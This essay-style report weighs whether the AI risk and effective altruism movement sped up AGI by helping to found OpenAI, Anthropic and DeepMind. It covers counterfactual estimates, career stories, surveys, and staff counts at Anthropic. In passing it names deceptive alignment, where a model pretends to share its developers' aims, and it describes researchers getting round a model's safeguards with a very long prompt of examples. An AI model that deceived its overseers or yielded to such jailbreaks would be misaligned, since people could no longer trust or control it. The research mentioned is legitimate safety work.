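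Habryka thought much of the new money was aimed directly at AGI, and so brought it closer by perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment would. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised his view of its impact by half. Christiano had a personal stake, because critics were asking whether his safety research had done harm. But both men laid out their reasoning step by step, and they disagreed mostly about one multiplier. Their estimates cover a single product launch, and the years of work that made the launch possible would add to them.

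Estimates for the whole movement are much larger and less careful. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, somebody angry about the labs put the acceleration at around five years in expectation, and another participant had thought people were talking about ten to forty. Habryka, who thought the community had played a substantial role in founding all three labs, gave only about a 3% chance that it had brought AGI forward by more than a decade. None of them explained how they arrived at their figures. Getting five years from the formula above would require extreme inputs. Even if the writing was certainly necessary and the lab was responsible for 80% of all progress, a substitute would have had to take more than six years to appear.

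### What the lag of follower models can show

The best models that anyone can download are now only months behind the best commercial ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted how many days such models took to match the scores of the leading closed models. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag on its own index had averaged four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in hacking skills.

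These developers had a leader to copy, so three or four months is a poor estimate of m and does not show that a missing lab would have made little difference. Most importantly, they knew that the approach worked. They could also read published methods, use the same software tools and test their models against better ones. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up the development of similar models than free computing power or open-source tools did. Followers also pay less. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's replica two years later, partly because chips had improved.

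So the lag in 2026 measures how long it takes to imitate a success. A substitute lab in 2015 would first have had to decide that AGI was worth attempting and then discover which methods worked, which would normally take longer. Three months is therefore closer to a minimum for m than to a best guess. The lag is better evidence about labs founded now. With so many capable followers, a new lab founded today by people worried about AI would probably bring AGI forward by much less than OpenAI did.

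### Whether to charge the labs to the movement

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 AI safety experts, between March 2023 and February 2024, whether their community had made any big mistakes. Nine criticised its reliance on abstract arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and eight thought it was too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong, though he wasn't sure how far the comparison held. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which published the interviews, said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

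The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available. The experts raised whatever mistakes came to mind, so the other twelve didn't necessarily approve of the labs. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT gave the public direct experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention. Filan's comparison with oil companies conveys how strange the history is, but it can't show how much AI development other companies would have done anyway.

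Three of the experts said that the community had neglected public outreach and government policy for too long. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, blamed an unconscious wish for the solution to be technical, since many of the people involved enjoyed technical work. Filan said that people in AI safety mostly try to influence companies from within, while environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies from outside. He found it hard to say which works better.

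The argument returned in 2026, when Asya Bergal published a defence of field-building. She works on it at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A commenter replied that the founding of all three labs resulted from field-building, loosely construed. The commenter thought field-building had probably been strongly net negative so far if the labs were counted, though it wasn't clear that they should be.

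Habryka answered that anyone who counts the costs that broadly must count the benefits as broadly too. Because of the movement, some people had a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and there was somewhere to turn for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but he also called the commenter's verdict quite plausible. Bergal was more confident. She doubted that a world without the acceleration would have gained much useful time, and thought it would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them. Her job is to fund field-building, so she has an interest in that conclusion, but she also described ways field-building could do harm.

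Habryka's rule is fair, but people also have to apply the counterfactual to both sides. If other companies would have built AI anyway, perhaps other people would have worried about it anyway. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar long before LessWrong. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point and added that companies would have studied how their models work regardless, because customers want reliable products. The best reply is that companies can sell better AI, but hardly anyone will pay for research into a danger that may never arrive. On that view, the movement was less necessary for the labs than for the safety field, so the counterfactual reduces its benefits less than its costs.

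Suppose, to use invented numbers, that with the movement 1,000 people work on safety for the ten years before powerful AI arrives, which makes 10,000 years of work. If only 300 people would have done so without it, but with an extra 3.6 months, the total would have been 3,090 years. If instead 700 people would have worked on safety anyway and the movement brought AI forward by five years, the total without it would have been 700 × 15 = 10,500 years, slightly more than with it. For the commenter to be right on this measure, the movement must have accelerated AI greatly and enlarged the field only modestly.

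The calculation treats all time as time for safety research, which favours the movement. Governments and the public also need time to adjust, and the race that Benjamin Hoffman warned about adds risk even if AI arrives on the same date. But anyone who blames the movement for Anthropic must also credit it with Anthropic's safety research and whatever good the founders' donations do.

The two sides were also comparing the movement with different alternatives. Bergal compared it with a world in which it never existed, while Filan's comparison suggests one in which it existed but its members refused to found or fund AI companies. Field-builders could then have trained researchers, published the same warnings and lobbied governments without launching OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the benefits Habryka listed would remain, except for influence inside the labs. So his reply is a much better defense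 of the decision to warn people about AI than of the decision to build it.

On the question of what to fund next, Bergal also argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest from people unconcerned about catastrophe that a new recruit or programme adds comparatively little to capabilities, even if that was not true in 2010 or 2015. The short lag of the follower models supports her argument. One participant in a related discussion thought this reasoning was too comfortable. He argued that most AI researchers still don't take superintelligence seriously, and that the few who think hard about what advanced AI will look like do a disproportionate amount to bring it about. He cited Anthropic, whose staff took the idea unusually seriously and caught up with older labs from far behind.

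## How readers of AI risk writing become lab employees

The labs had few founders, and several of them already knew one another. Far more people joined later as employees, and some of those started by reading a warning about AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects accounts from people who now work on AI risk, several of whom describe how they went from reading their first book on the subject to getting their first job in the field.

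### From a free book to a job offer

Gabriel Wu works at OpenAI on alignment, research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend. When he arrived at Harvard, somebody gave him *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival. Harvard had no formal AI safety group then, but seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about such threats, and Wu joined them. He attended a long workshop in California. The next winter he went to a bootcamp connected with Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, to study the inner workings of neural networks. There he met people from Constellation, a centre that houses several safety organisations, and he applied for an internship at Redwood.

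After some older students graduated, Wu became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. He worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and applied to labs. Several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI.

When asked what had mattered most, Wu named the students who ran the Harvard group and "made sure to bump me to apply to things". He thought he would have been much less likely to do the bootcamp without them. He went to the dining hall because of the book, but each later step came through someone he had met at the previous one. All of those people worked on safety or wanted to, which helps explain why he applied for safety jobs.

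Marius Hobbhahn took longer and ended up outside the labs. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. To prepare for safety work, he took degrees in cognitive science and computer science at the same time, then a master's in machine learning, and began a doctorate. He started safety research in 2022 on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and paused his doctorate to do MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and that nobody was testing models for it. He founded Apollo Research to run those tests, and says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

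In the seven years between the book and the grant, Hobbhahn acquired the training that a capabilities team would want. He recalled wondering whether safety work was financially responsible and what would happen to his career, and said the grant left him with no excuse. Without it, an industry job would have been an obvious use for his degrees.

Neel Nanda read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, at 14, and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At Cambridge he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, persuaded him to stop waiting until he was certain, and put him in touch with people who worked on AI safety. In 2020 he nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but did three safety internships instead, one of them at DeepMind.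 Anthropic then offered him a job, and he now works at Google DeepMind. If he had never read Yudkowsky, he would probably have gone to a trading firm instead of into safety research.

Other people thought the programmes had mostly saved them time. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants on AI governance, guessed that having friends at Oxford who took AI safety seriously sped her up by about six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell said he would probably have got into the field anyway, but more slowly.

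Bergal picked these people because she thought their work was valuable, and she acknowledges that they are cherry-picked. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the summaries, which she edited lightly. Her team also funds many of the programmes. She would have been unlikely to include someone who went to the same dinners and bootcamps and now trains frontier models.

### Straight from the book to the lab

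Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, "immediately decided" that he had to join OpenAI after reading *Superintelligence* in about 2016. In a podcast interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said that he had grown up on science fiction and could easily imagine machines that think, but that when he read the book, the difficulty of making such machines share human values "really became real for me". He knew of OpenAI only because a friend knew Greg Brockman.

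At OpenAI, Mann became one of the first authors of the GPT-3 paper. He gave demonstrations that helped the company raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and he transferred the model to Microsoft's systems so Microsoft could offer it to customers. He later left with Anthropic's other founders because he felt safety was not OpenAI's top priority.

Mann's case is the clearest published example of a warning leading directly to capabilities work. It is strong evidence that the warning influenced him, since he names the book and the decision, though he was recalling them nine years later. It is weaker evidence that the warning sped up AI development, because OpenAI would have hired another engineer in his place, and his effect on the date of GPT-3 depends on how much more he contributed than that engineer would have.

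The date may partly explain the difference between Mann and the others. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, puts the number of people working full-time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. A worried engineer in 2016 had hardly any safety jobs to apply for, and OpenAI was a new non-profit that said it wanted AI to benefit everyone. Wu and Hobbhahn had bootcamps, grants and mentors. On this view, field-building gave later readers an alternative to going straight to a lab, although the labs now also offer far more jobs.

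Mann's fear has also lessened. He told the interviewer that language models understand human values better than he had expected from Bostrom's book, and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome somewhere between 0 and 10%. He still thinks the danger is large enough to deserve far more work. A reader can join a lab because of a frightening book and still work there after coming to find the book less convincing.

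### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

Personal accounts can't show how common each route is. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran two surveys on what had influenced people's careers.

Open Philanthropy limited its 2020 survey to 242 people it invited. It paid $200 to each of the 217 who answered, and many of them spent about three hours on the survey. The funder's advisers had recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, in fields that included AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. The respondents were an unusual group, and 61% of them had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

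Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports how respondents divided credit among 34 listed influences. Organisations got 60–70%, written work 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. When another question also let people credit conversations with individuals, those conversations got about 30% and written work about 15%. The works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were still among the strongest influences on the list, level with whole organisations. OpenAI was in the next tier, along with LessWrong, so respondents credited a frontier lab with helping them towards careers that a funder worried about AI considered valuable.

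In 2023 the team asked people to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. The sample included lab employees, staff of organisations that work on AI risk, and promising people early in their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Bergal published counts of the common answers from 329 people, and some of these counts are below.

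| Influence named in the top four | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| The philosopher Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Bergal warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of the funder's programmes. The answers mostly describe events between 2020 and 2022, so they provide little evidence about MATS, which had just begun, or about the many people who discovered AI through ChatGPT.

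People who repeat the result tend to leave out these warnings. The 80,000 Hours career guide says that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path, and it uses this as evidence that field-building works. 80,000 Hours was one of the funded organisations and the second most common answer.

Neither survey can show how many readers went into capabilities work, because both started with people the funder already valued and asked how they had got there. Rose wrote that the 2020 data were primarily about "success stories" and captured very little about people who had started on the path and then left it. The surveys give the share of valued people who had been influenced by a book or a group. Estimating how many readers moved into capabilities work would require knowing what share of everyone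 influenced in this way went on to build more powerful AI.

The 2023 survey doesn't measure how many members of university groups went on to train models at a lab. If 2,000 students had joined groups in the years before it (an invented number), the 82 respondents who named a group would have given the same answers whether 20 or 400 of the others had gone to train models at a lab. The sample did include lab employees, but the published table doesn't separate them from other respondents or distinguish safety staff from capabilities staff.

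### Books compared with programmes

Bergal thinks writing about AI risk is a bigger gamble than running courses, retreats or conferences. A few books and blogs have been extremely influential, but most people who write about AI risk should expect a small audience. In her experience, courses and events can change careers without being outstanding. She thinks this is because newcomers meet professionals and peers there, and begin to take seriously a career change they had only thought about online in a detached way. She calls this speculation from anecdotes, though Wu's and Nanda's accounts fit it well.

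The 2023 answers support her view of writing. Of the 106 mentions of individual writers' work in the published list, 37 were of Yudkowsky's. The list also leaves out writers whose work hardly anyone named, and there must be many such bloggers.

The evidence about programmes is more mixed. Rose found that in 2020 four university groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 40–55% of all the credit respondents gave to groups. Those groups may have been outstanding, or the advisers may have known more people from those universities. The 2023 table also combines all university groups in one row but lists writers separately, which makes groups look further ahead of books than they were.

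Reading and personal contact work together. Hobbhahn and Wu were handed their books in person. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and LessWrong at school but did not expect AGI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism, in about 2020. He ranked his university's effective altruism group first among his influences, *The Precipice* second and the Harry Potter story fourth.

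Organisers can steer people more than authors can, and this is probably the difference that matters for who ends up in capabilities work. Organisers choose whom to admit and can introduce them to people who hire for safety work. An author has no control over who reads the book or what they do next, and Mann, who was reading on his own, chose a lab he had heard of through a friend. So a larger share of the people persuaded by books than of those persuaded by organisers may well go into capabilities work, but nobody seems to have measured this.

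### How a safety career can become capabilities work

Some readers take a capabilities job on purpose, planning to learn there and move to safety later. Nick Joseph, who runs the first and most expensive stage of model training at Anthropic, is sceptical of this plan. He told 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that the field was young enough for people to contribute without years of preparation, and was growing so fast that early work mattered most. Only tens of people had worked on large language models in 2021, he said, compared with thousands three years later. Someone who expects AGI in five years and spends two of them building skills would use up much of the time left.

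Joseph was more willing to defend capabilities work itself. The interviewer raised the view of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, that such jobs do harm by leaving less time to solve safety problems. Joseph gave Anthropic's usual reply, that safety research needs capable models. He pointed out that Anthropic's safety researchers had got round a model's safeguards by filling a very long prompt with examples, which they could only do once models accepted long prompts. He advised anyone considering such a job to ask staff how their work leads to a better outcome, to talk to safety researchers inside and outside the company, and to judge whether its leaders will keep to their plan.

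Safety staff may also help with capabilities without changing jobs. Before Anthropic launched its model Opus, Joseph said, his team lacked the people for one critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, who led some of the company's safety research, for help, and Perez and most of his team spent the next two weeks on it. This reassured Joseph that the safety team also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. By this report's definitions, the project was capabilities work. The safety researchers did it willingly, because they shared the company's reasoning and a colleague needed help.

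Joseph also said that he would not refuse any work at Anthropic. If he thought something was harmful, he would write down his case and argue it with the person responsible, because if he opted out, somebody else would do it. That may be true of a single project, but a safety researcher who accepts this argument has little reason ever to turn down capabilities work.

In other cases the safety work itself improves the product. Mann said that users of Claude 3 Opus especially loved its character, which was "directly a result of our alignment research". He said Anthropic's founders had at first expected to trade safety against competitiveness, then found that work on one helped the other. Carlsmith's work on Claude's character therefore makes the model safer and attracts customers. At OpenAI, Andrea Vallone founded a safety research team called Model Policy and led research on how chatbots should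 answer people in emotional distress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she also contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. It is hard to say how much of her three years there counted as safety work.

Company reorganisations also move safety staff, whether or not they planned to move. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after its co-leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In February 2026 the company disbanded another team, which had worked on keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ropek (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*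 that OpenAI gave the team's members other roles, but does not say how many of those roles were in safety.

Later that year Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left. According to The Next Web, a note to employees announcing the change said it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development". Integration could give safety researchers a say in a model's design while much of it can still be changed, but it could also leave them reporting to managers whose main concern is the launch date.

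Money also draws people into capabilities work, though hardly anyone says publicly that they moved for it. The 80,000 Hours guide concedes that AI companies can pay people millions of dollars to speed up progress and that safety organisations can't match this. In mid-2025 Meta was offering some researchers about $100 million over four years. Mann thought the figure was real and even cheap, because running Anthropic's models 1% or 5% more efficiently would be worth so much. Offers made on that basis reward capabilities skills. He said that Anthropic had lost fewer people than its rivals because its staff believed they could affect the future of humanity there. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, concern about AI helps a frontier lab keep engineers whom a competitor would pay more.

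People also move the other way. Danny Hernandez, an early researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, became known for measuring AI progress and helped show that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew tenfold every year between 2012 and 2017. By the time he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he was focusing on alignment. John Schulman's path is harder to classify. He co-founded OpenAI and led alignment work there, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and about six months later joined Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, went to the same start-up.

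All of this evidence about movement inside and between labs is anecdotal. The people who describe it are mostly senior, still employed by a lab, or well known enough for journalists to report their departure. A junior researcher who joined a safety team after reading *Superintelligence* and drifted into product work would leave no public trace beyond a changed job title. The 80,000 Hours guide says, without giving counts, that its staff have seen field-building steer people into harmful work but that this is significantly rarer than the good outcomes.

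## Counting lab staff who came through effective altruism and AI risk communities

Finding out how many lab employees came through effective altruism or the rationalist community would require starting with the labs' own staff rather than people a funder already valued.

A proper count would need a definition of membership and a full list of current and former employees. It would also need each person's role, because a reader of Bostrom who tests models for danger should be counted separately from one who trains larger models. Finally, it would need the date each person first encountered the community, since some people join it after they join a lab. No lab seems to have published this information, so outsiders have to rely on community surveys, a public database, and what journalists and employees mention.

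### Who counts as a member

Leopold Aschenbrenner is hard to classify. He worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to effective altruism, and at the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Bankman-Fried's FTX. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2024, after leaving, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was a few years away and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He now runs an investment firm that bets on AGI.

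A congressional commission later recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West had written that he used to find it a bit silly to worry that discussing the power of AI could set off an arms race, since defence officials would never listen to "random internet charity nerds". Aschenbrenner's essay had become his main counterexample. One person replied that the essay might have done enough harm to make the movement's overall effect on the world negative. Another searched the commission's report and found no mention of Aschenbrenner, though he admitted this proved little.

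The argument then turned to whether Aschenbrenner was an effective altruist. One participant noted that he had worked for the movement's institutions, had once identified with it, probably knew many of its members in the Bay Area, and thought that making AI safe was one of the world's most important problems. But the participant added that effective altruism is about more than AI, that many effective altruists had criticised the essay, and that Aschenbrenner did not seem to have used the label recently. Somebody answered that a man who had helped run the Future Fund was "pretty clearly an EA", or at most a very recent former one, though this didn't make the movement responsible for everything he did. The first participant replied that it depended on the definition, and wondered who "we" were when people asked "How could we have done something so terrible".

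West said he had not meant to claim that any particular person counted. The others had a stake in the answer because it decided whether the movement was to blame. Members are tempted to leave out people who embarrass them, while critics are tempted to count anyone who once worked for a related charity. Whoever does the counting should therefore choose the definition before looking at the names.

The count depends heavily on how membership is defined. The 2023 LessWrong community survey received 558 responses and covered several kinds of involvement. Nearly all respondents would count as members if reading LessWrong were enough, but stricter tests give very different results.

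| Test of membership | Share who pass |
|---|---|
| Has registered an account on LessWrong | 77% |
| Considers themselves part of effective altruism, at least "sorta" | 63% |
| Has been to a LessWrong meetup | 40% |
| Has read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's main series of essays | 38% |
| Gives a plain "yes" to being part of effective altruism | 28% |
| Goes to meetups regularly | 14% |

Someone who wanted a large number could honestly report four or five times as many members as someone who wanted a small one.

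Another possible test is whether a person took a grant. This would count Marius Hobbhahn, who began safety research on one, but not someone who read a book and applied for a job. It also doesn't work for grants to organisations. Open Philanthropy's $30 million helped fund OpenAI as a whole from 2017, but that doesn't make everyone who worked there that year an effective altruist.

Some people also adopt the effective altruist label late. Benjamin Mann, who went to OpenAI because of *Superintelligence*, published a blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" only in 2019, so a 2017 count of self-described effective altruists would have missed him.

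### How many people work at the labs

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an article on a site with no named author. Anthropic had about 1,500, according to the same article. Both companies were growing so fast that any estimate of the share of their staff who came through effective altruism and AI risk communities will be wrong a few months later.

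The most widely repeated figure for safety staff is 373, from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column of 18 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson called the tally "a rough estimate".

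Mentat complained that Olson had not disclosed the counting method and that "safety" could include some or all of alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their flaws, content moderators and policy staff. The figure is therefore a journalist's informed guess, and the breakdown is second-hand.

OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of its workforce. Excluding OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. If 100 of those worked at Anthropic, they would be nearly 7% of its staff, a higher share than at OpenAI but still a small minority at a company that gives safety as its reason for existing.

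A separate estimate from 2025 put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. Three years earlier, the same compiler had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. The compiler guessed each team's size from its research agenda and papers. Some readers thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly small, and the compiler agreed that they might be too low, since both companies had grown quickly and many employees work on safety only part of the time. Olson's figure for four labs is about a third of this worldwide total, so the two estimates don't obviously conflict.

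The number of safety staff at a lab doesn't show how many of its employees came through AI risk communities. A specialist in online abuse might join the safety staff without ever having heard of Nick Bostrom, while Ben Mann, who had read him, worked on GPT-3, a capabilities project.

### Surveys and databases

The effective altruism movement's own survey can't identify which respondents work at frontier AI labs. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents. Asked for their main career strategy, 18.5% chose research and 15%, up from 10.2% in 2022, chose earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Those categories don't separate frontier labs from universities, charities and banks. An Anthropic safety researcher would probably tick "research", and so might a colleague who makes the models more powerful. An engineer who trains models for a very large salary and gives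 away a third of it might tick "earning to give".

The survey's organizers warned that nobody can check how representative the answers are, because the movement's true make-up is unknown. They suspected that the least involved members were the least likely to respond. Those members would also be the hardest to identify in a count of lab staff.

The LessWrong surveys come a little closer, because they include a category for people who work or study in AI. *2022 Survey Results* counted 32 people in that category, or 18.0% of those who answered. In 2023 it was 82 people, or 15.6%. The category includes students, academics and people at ordinary software companies, so at most 82 respondents worked on AI at a frontier lab, and probably far fewer. The respondents were also volunteers. A few hundred people fill in the form in a typical recent year, compared with 3,083 in 2016, and the drop may have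 more to do with how widely the organisers advertised the survey than with how many people read the site. The announcement of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* rightly called the demographic answers "our best view into who's using the site", but they are a poor substitute for a list of a company's employees.

Another census, now run through 80,000 Hours, collects the details of people interested in reducing risks to humanity's survival. Its organisers count some safety teams at big companies and most safety organisations as working on AI risk, but leave out roles focused on capabilities. This makes sense for a directory of people to hire or invite to events, but it means that a reader of *Superintelligence* who now trains models falls outside the definition, even if everyone responds.

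AI Watch, a public database that Issa Rice maintains, instead records individual jobs. A typical entry gives a person's name, organisation, title, start and end dates, type of employment and cause area, with links to a staff page or professional profile. The database covers charities and research groups connected with effective altruism, including the FTX Future Fund and Harvard's student AI safety group. Matching its entries against lab staff could identify employees, such as Aschenbrenner, who had previously been part of these organisations.

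The database would miss anyone whose involvement was unpaid or private, such as people who attended dinners, read blogs or worked at an organisation that never published its staff. Many entries have no dates, which makes it hard to tell which job came first, and there is no field for what led a person into AI. The database could establish a minimum number of staff who had worked in the movement's organisations, but not a total.

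Surveys of safety researchers have a similar but narrower problem. One survey of people working on alignment listed OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its respondents' employers, but it listed a company if even one respondent was willing to name it.

### What people have claimed about the labs

The best count for any lab comes from Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco the month before. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab had fewer than half as many combined.

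About 2% of Anthropic's staff had therefore registered. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together had around 9,500 employees, going by Olson's total and the estimate for Anthropic, so their rate was below 0.2% even before adding Meta's staff to the denominator. Geography explains part of the difference, because Google DeepMind is based in London and Anthropic in San Francisco, but OpenAI is in San Francisco too.

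Transformer also reported that the co-founder Jack Clark, like Dario Amodei and Askell, had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and guessed that "dozens, if not hundreds" of other employees had done so. The article gives no source for the guess, but it is some evidence, since Transformer's reporters know these communities well and its main funder, as it disclosed, is Coefficient Giving. Still, the guess could mean 24 signatories or 400, and the pledge is about charity, so signing it doesn't show that someone worried about AI.

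Other kinds of giving are weaker evidence of ties to effective altruism. According to a participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's wealth, for most of the company's history new staff could pledge up to half of their shares to non-profits and Anthropic would match the pledge three to one. That would have given even someone with no interest in effective altruism a good reason to pledge.

Insiders have described how common such staff are without giving numbers. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote on the movement's forum that they knew many colleagues who did too. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is well placed to know, wrote that "a lot of our employees are socially integrated into the AI safety community". He was explaining why Anthropic's staff might become large donors to the same non-profits that could review its safety claims. That is awkward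 for the company, so he had little reason to exaggerate. However, he was describing social ties, which a new employee can form after joining.

The closest thing to a claim that "most" people at the labs belong to these communities is a forum comment on a different question. The commenter felt that almost all the "top-tier positive contributors" to shaping AGI had the values of effective altruism, and named thirteen people who had posted or commented on the forum, including Neel Nanda, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. The commenter was judging values such as altruism and a willingness to take strange ideas seriously, and conceded that some of the thirteen would reject the effective altruist label. The commenter also considered only people whose influence they thought was good, and admitted knowing a lot of effective altruists.

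At least four of the thirteen work at frontier labs, and most of the others work at outside safety organisations. Another participant objected that the people who really shape AGI are those building models at the leading companies, and that he would not say almost all of them had such values. A third pointed out that the claim becomes nearly true by definition if "top-tier" means preventing an AI catastrophe, because effective altruists have spent years steering people into that small field. The comment was never a statistic about lab employees, but it could easily be mistaken for one if repeated without its qualifications.

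### An estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic is the best lab to make an estimate for because there is the most evidence about it and it probably has the highest share of members. A member here is anyone who identifies with or takes part in effective altruism or the rationalist community. The estimate uses the headcount of 1,500 from March 2026, close to the date of the conference.

The low figure for all staff, about 27, counts only the conference registrants who were not recruiters. It would be correct only if nobody else at the company were a member, which can't be right. The high figure, 300, comes from treating the 30 registrants as a tenth of the members. That rate is roughly in line with the LessWrong survey, in which 14% regularly went to meetups. Respondents were probably more involved than the average member, so a lower rate seems reasonable. But registering for a single conference differs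 from attending meetups, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

The estimate for safety staff assumes a total of 100 people. The low figure assumes that half of the 27 registrants worked on safety. The high figure uses the 60% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey who credited a funded programme or organisation, which is generous given how the funder found them.

The usual list of seven founders omits Mann, who also has the title of founder, so this count covers eight people. The low figure of three counts Dario Amodei and Clark, who signed the pledge, and Mann, who adopted the label. The high figure of six adds Daniela Amodei, because of her long ties to the movement, and Chris Olah and Tom Brown, because they had co-written safety papers before the company existed.

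| Group at Anthropic | Size | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,500 | 27 (2%) | 300 (20%) |
| Safety staff | 100 | 14 (14%) | 60 (60%) |
| Founders | 8 | 3 (38%) | 6 (75%) |

The range for all staff is very wide, but even its upper end is well below half. If members made up half of Anthropic, only one in 25 of them would have registered for a large conference in the company's home city. That rate seems too low for people with a real attachment to these communities, though busy engineers may skip conferences. The shares at the other labs are probably much lower, since few of their staff registered. If one in ten members also registered there, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would have fewer than 150 members among 9,500 people, or under 2%.

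The safety figures depend on the guess that Anthropic had 100 safety staff. If it had 150, the low estimate of the share would fall to 9%. The founders are easier to count because people have written so much about them, but counting one person more or fewer changes the share by 12 or 13 percentage points.

A looser definition that included anyone who had read some AI risk writing before applying would give much larger numbers, perhaps more than half of Anthropic's staff. But many people in the industry have read *Superintelligence* as they would any other well-known book about their field, and counting them all as products of the community would make the label almost meaningless.

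### Why the founders and the staff look so different

A company's first employees are often its founders' friends and former colleagues, while later hires come from a wider range of places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of Anthropic's first 40 employees were members of the effective altruism or AI risk communities, and that 5% of everyone it hired afterwards was. If nobody had left, the company would have had 30 + 0.05 × 1,460 = 103 members by the time it reached 1,500 people. Their share of staff would have fallen from 75% to 7%, although their number had more than tripled.

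Senior jobs change hands more slowly than the headcount grows. If the ten most senior people at this imaginary company all came from the first 40, seven or eight of them would probably be members. A journalist who interviewed the executives would conclude that the movement ran the company, even though only about one in four canteen tables of four people would include a member.

Growth has also shifted towards jobs that have little to do with AI risk. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Much of the increase was in technical staff who help business clients use AI. Few of these people are likely to have come through AI risk communities. If OpenAI hired no one from a particular group after March 2026, that group's share of staff would fall by over two-fifths by the time the company reached 8,000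 people.

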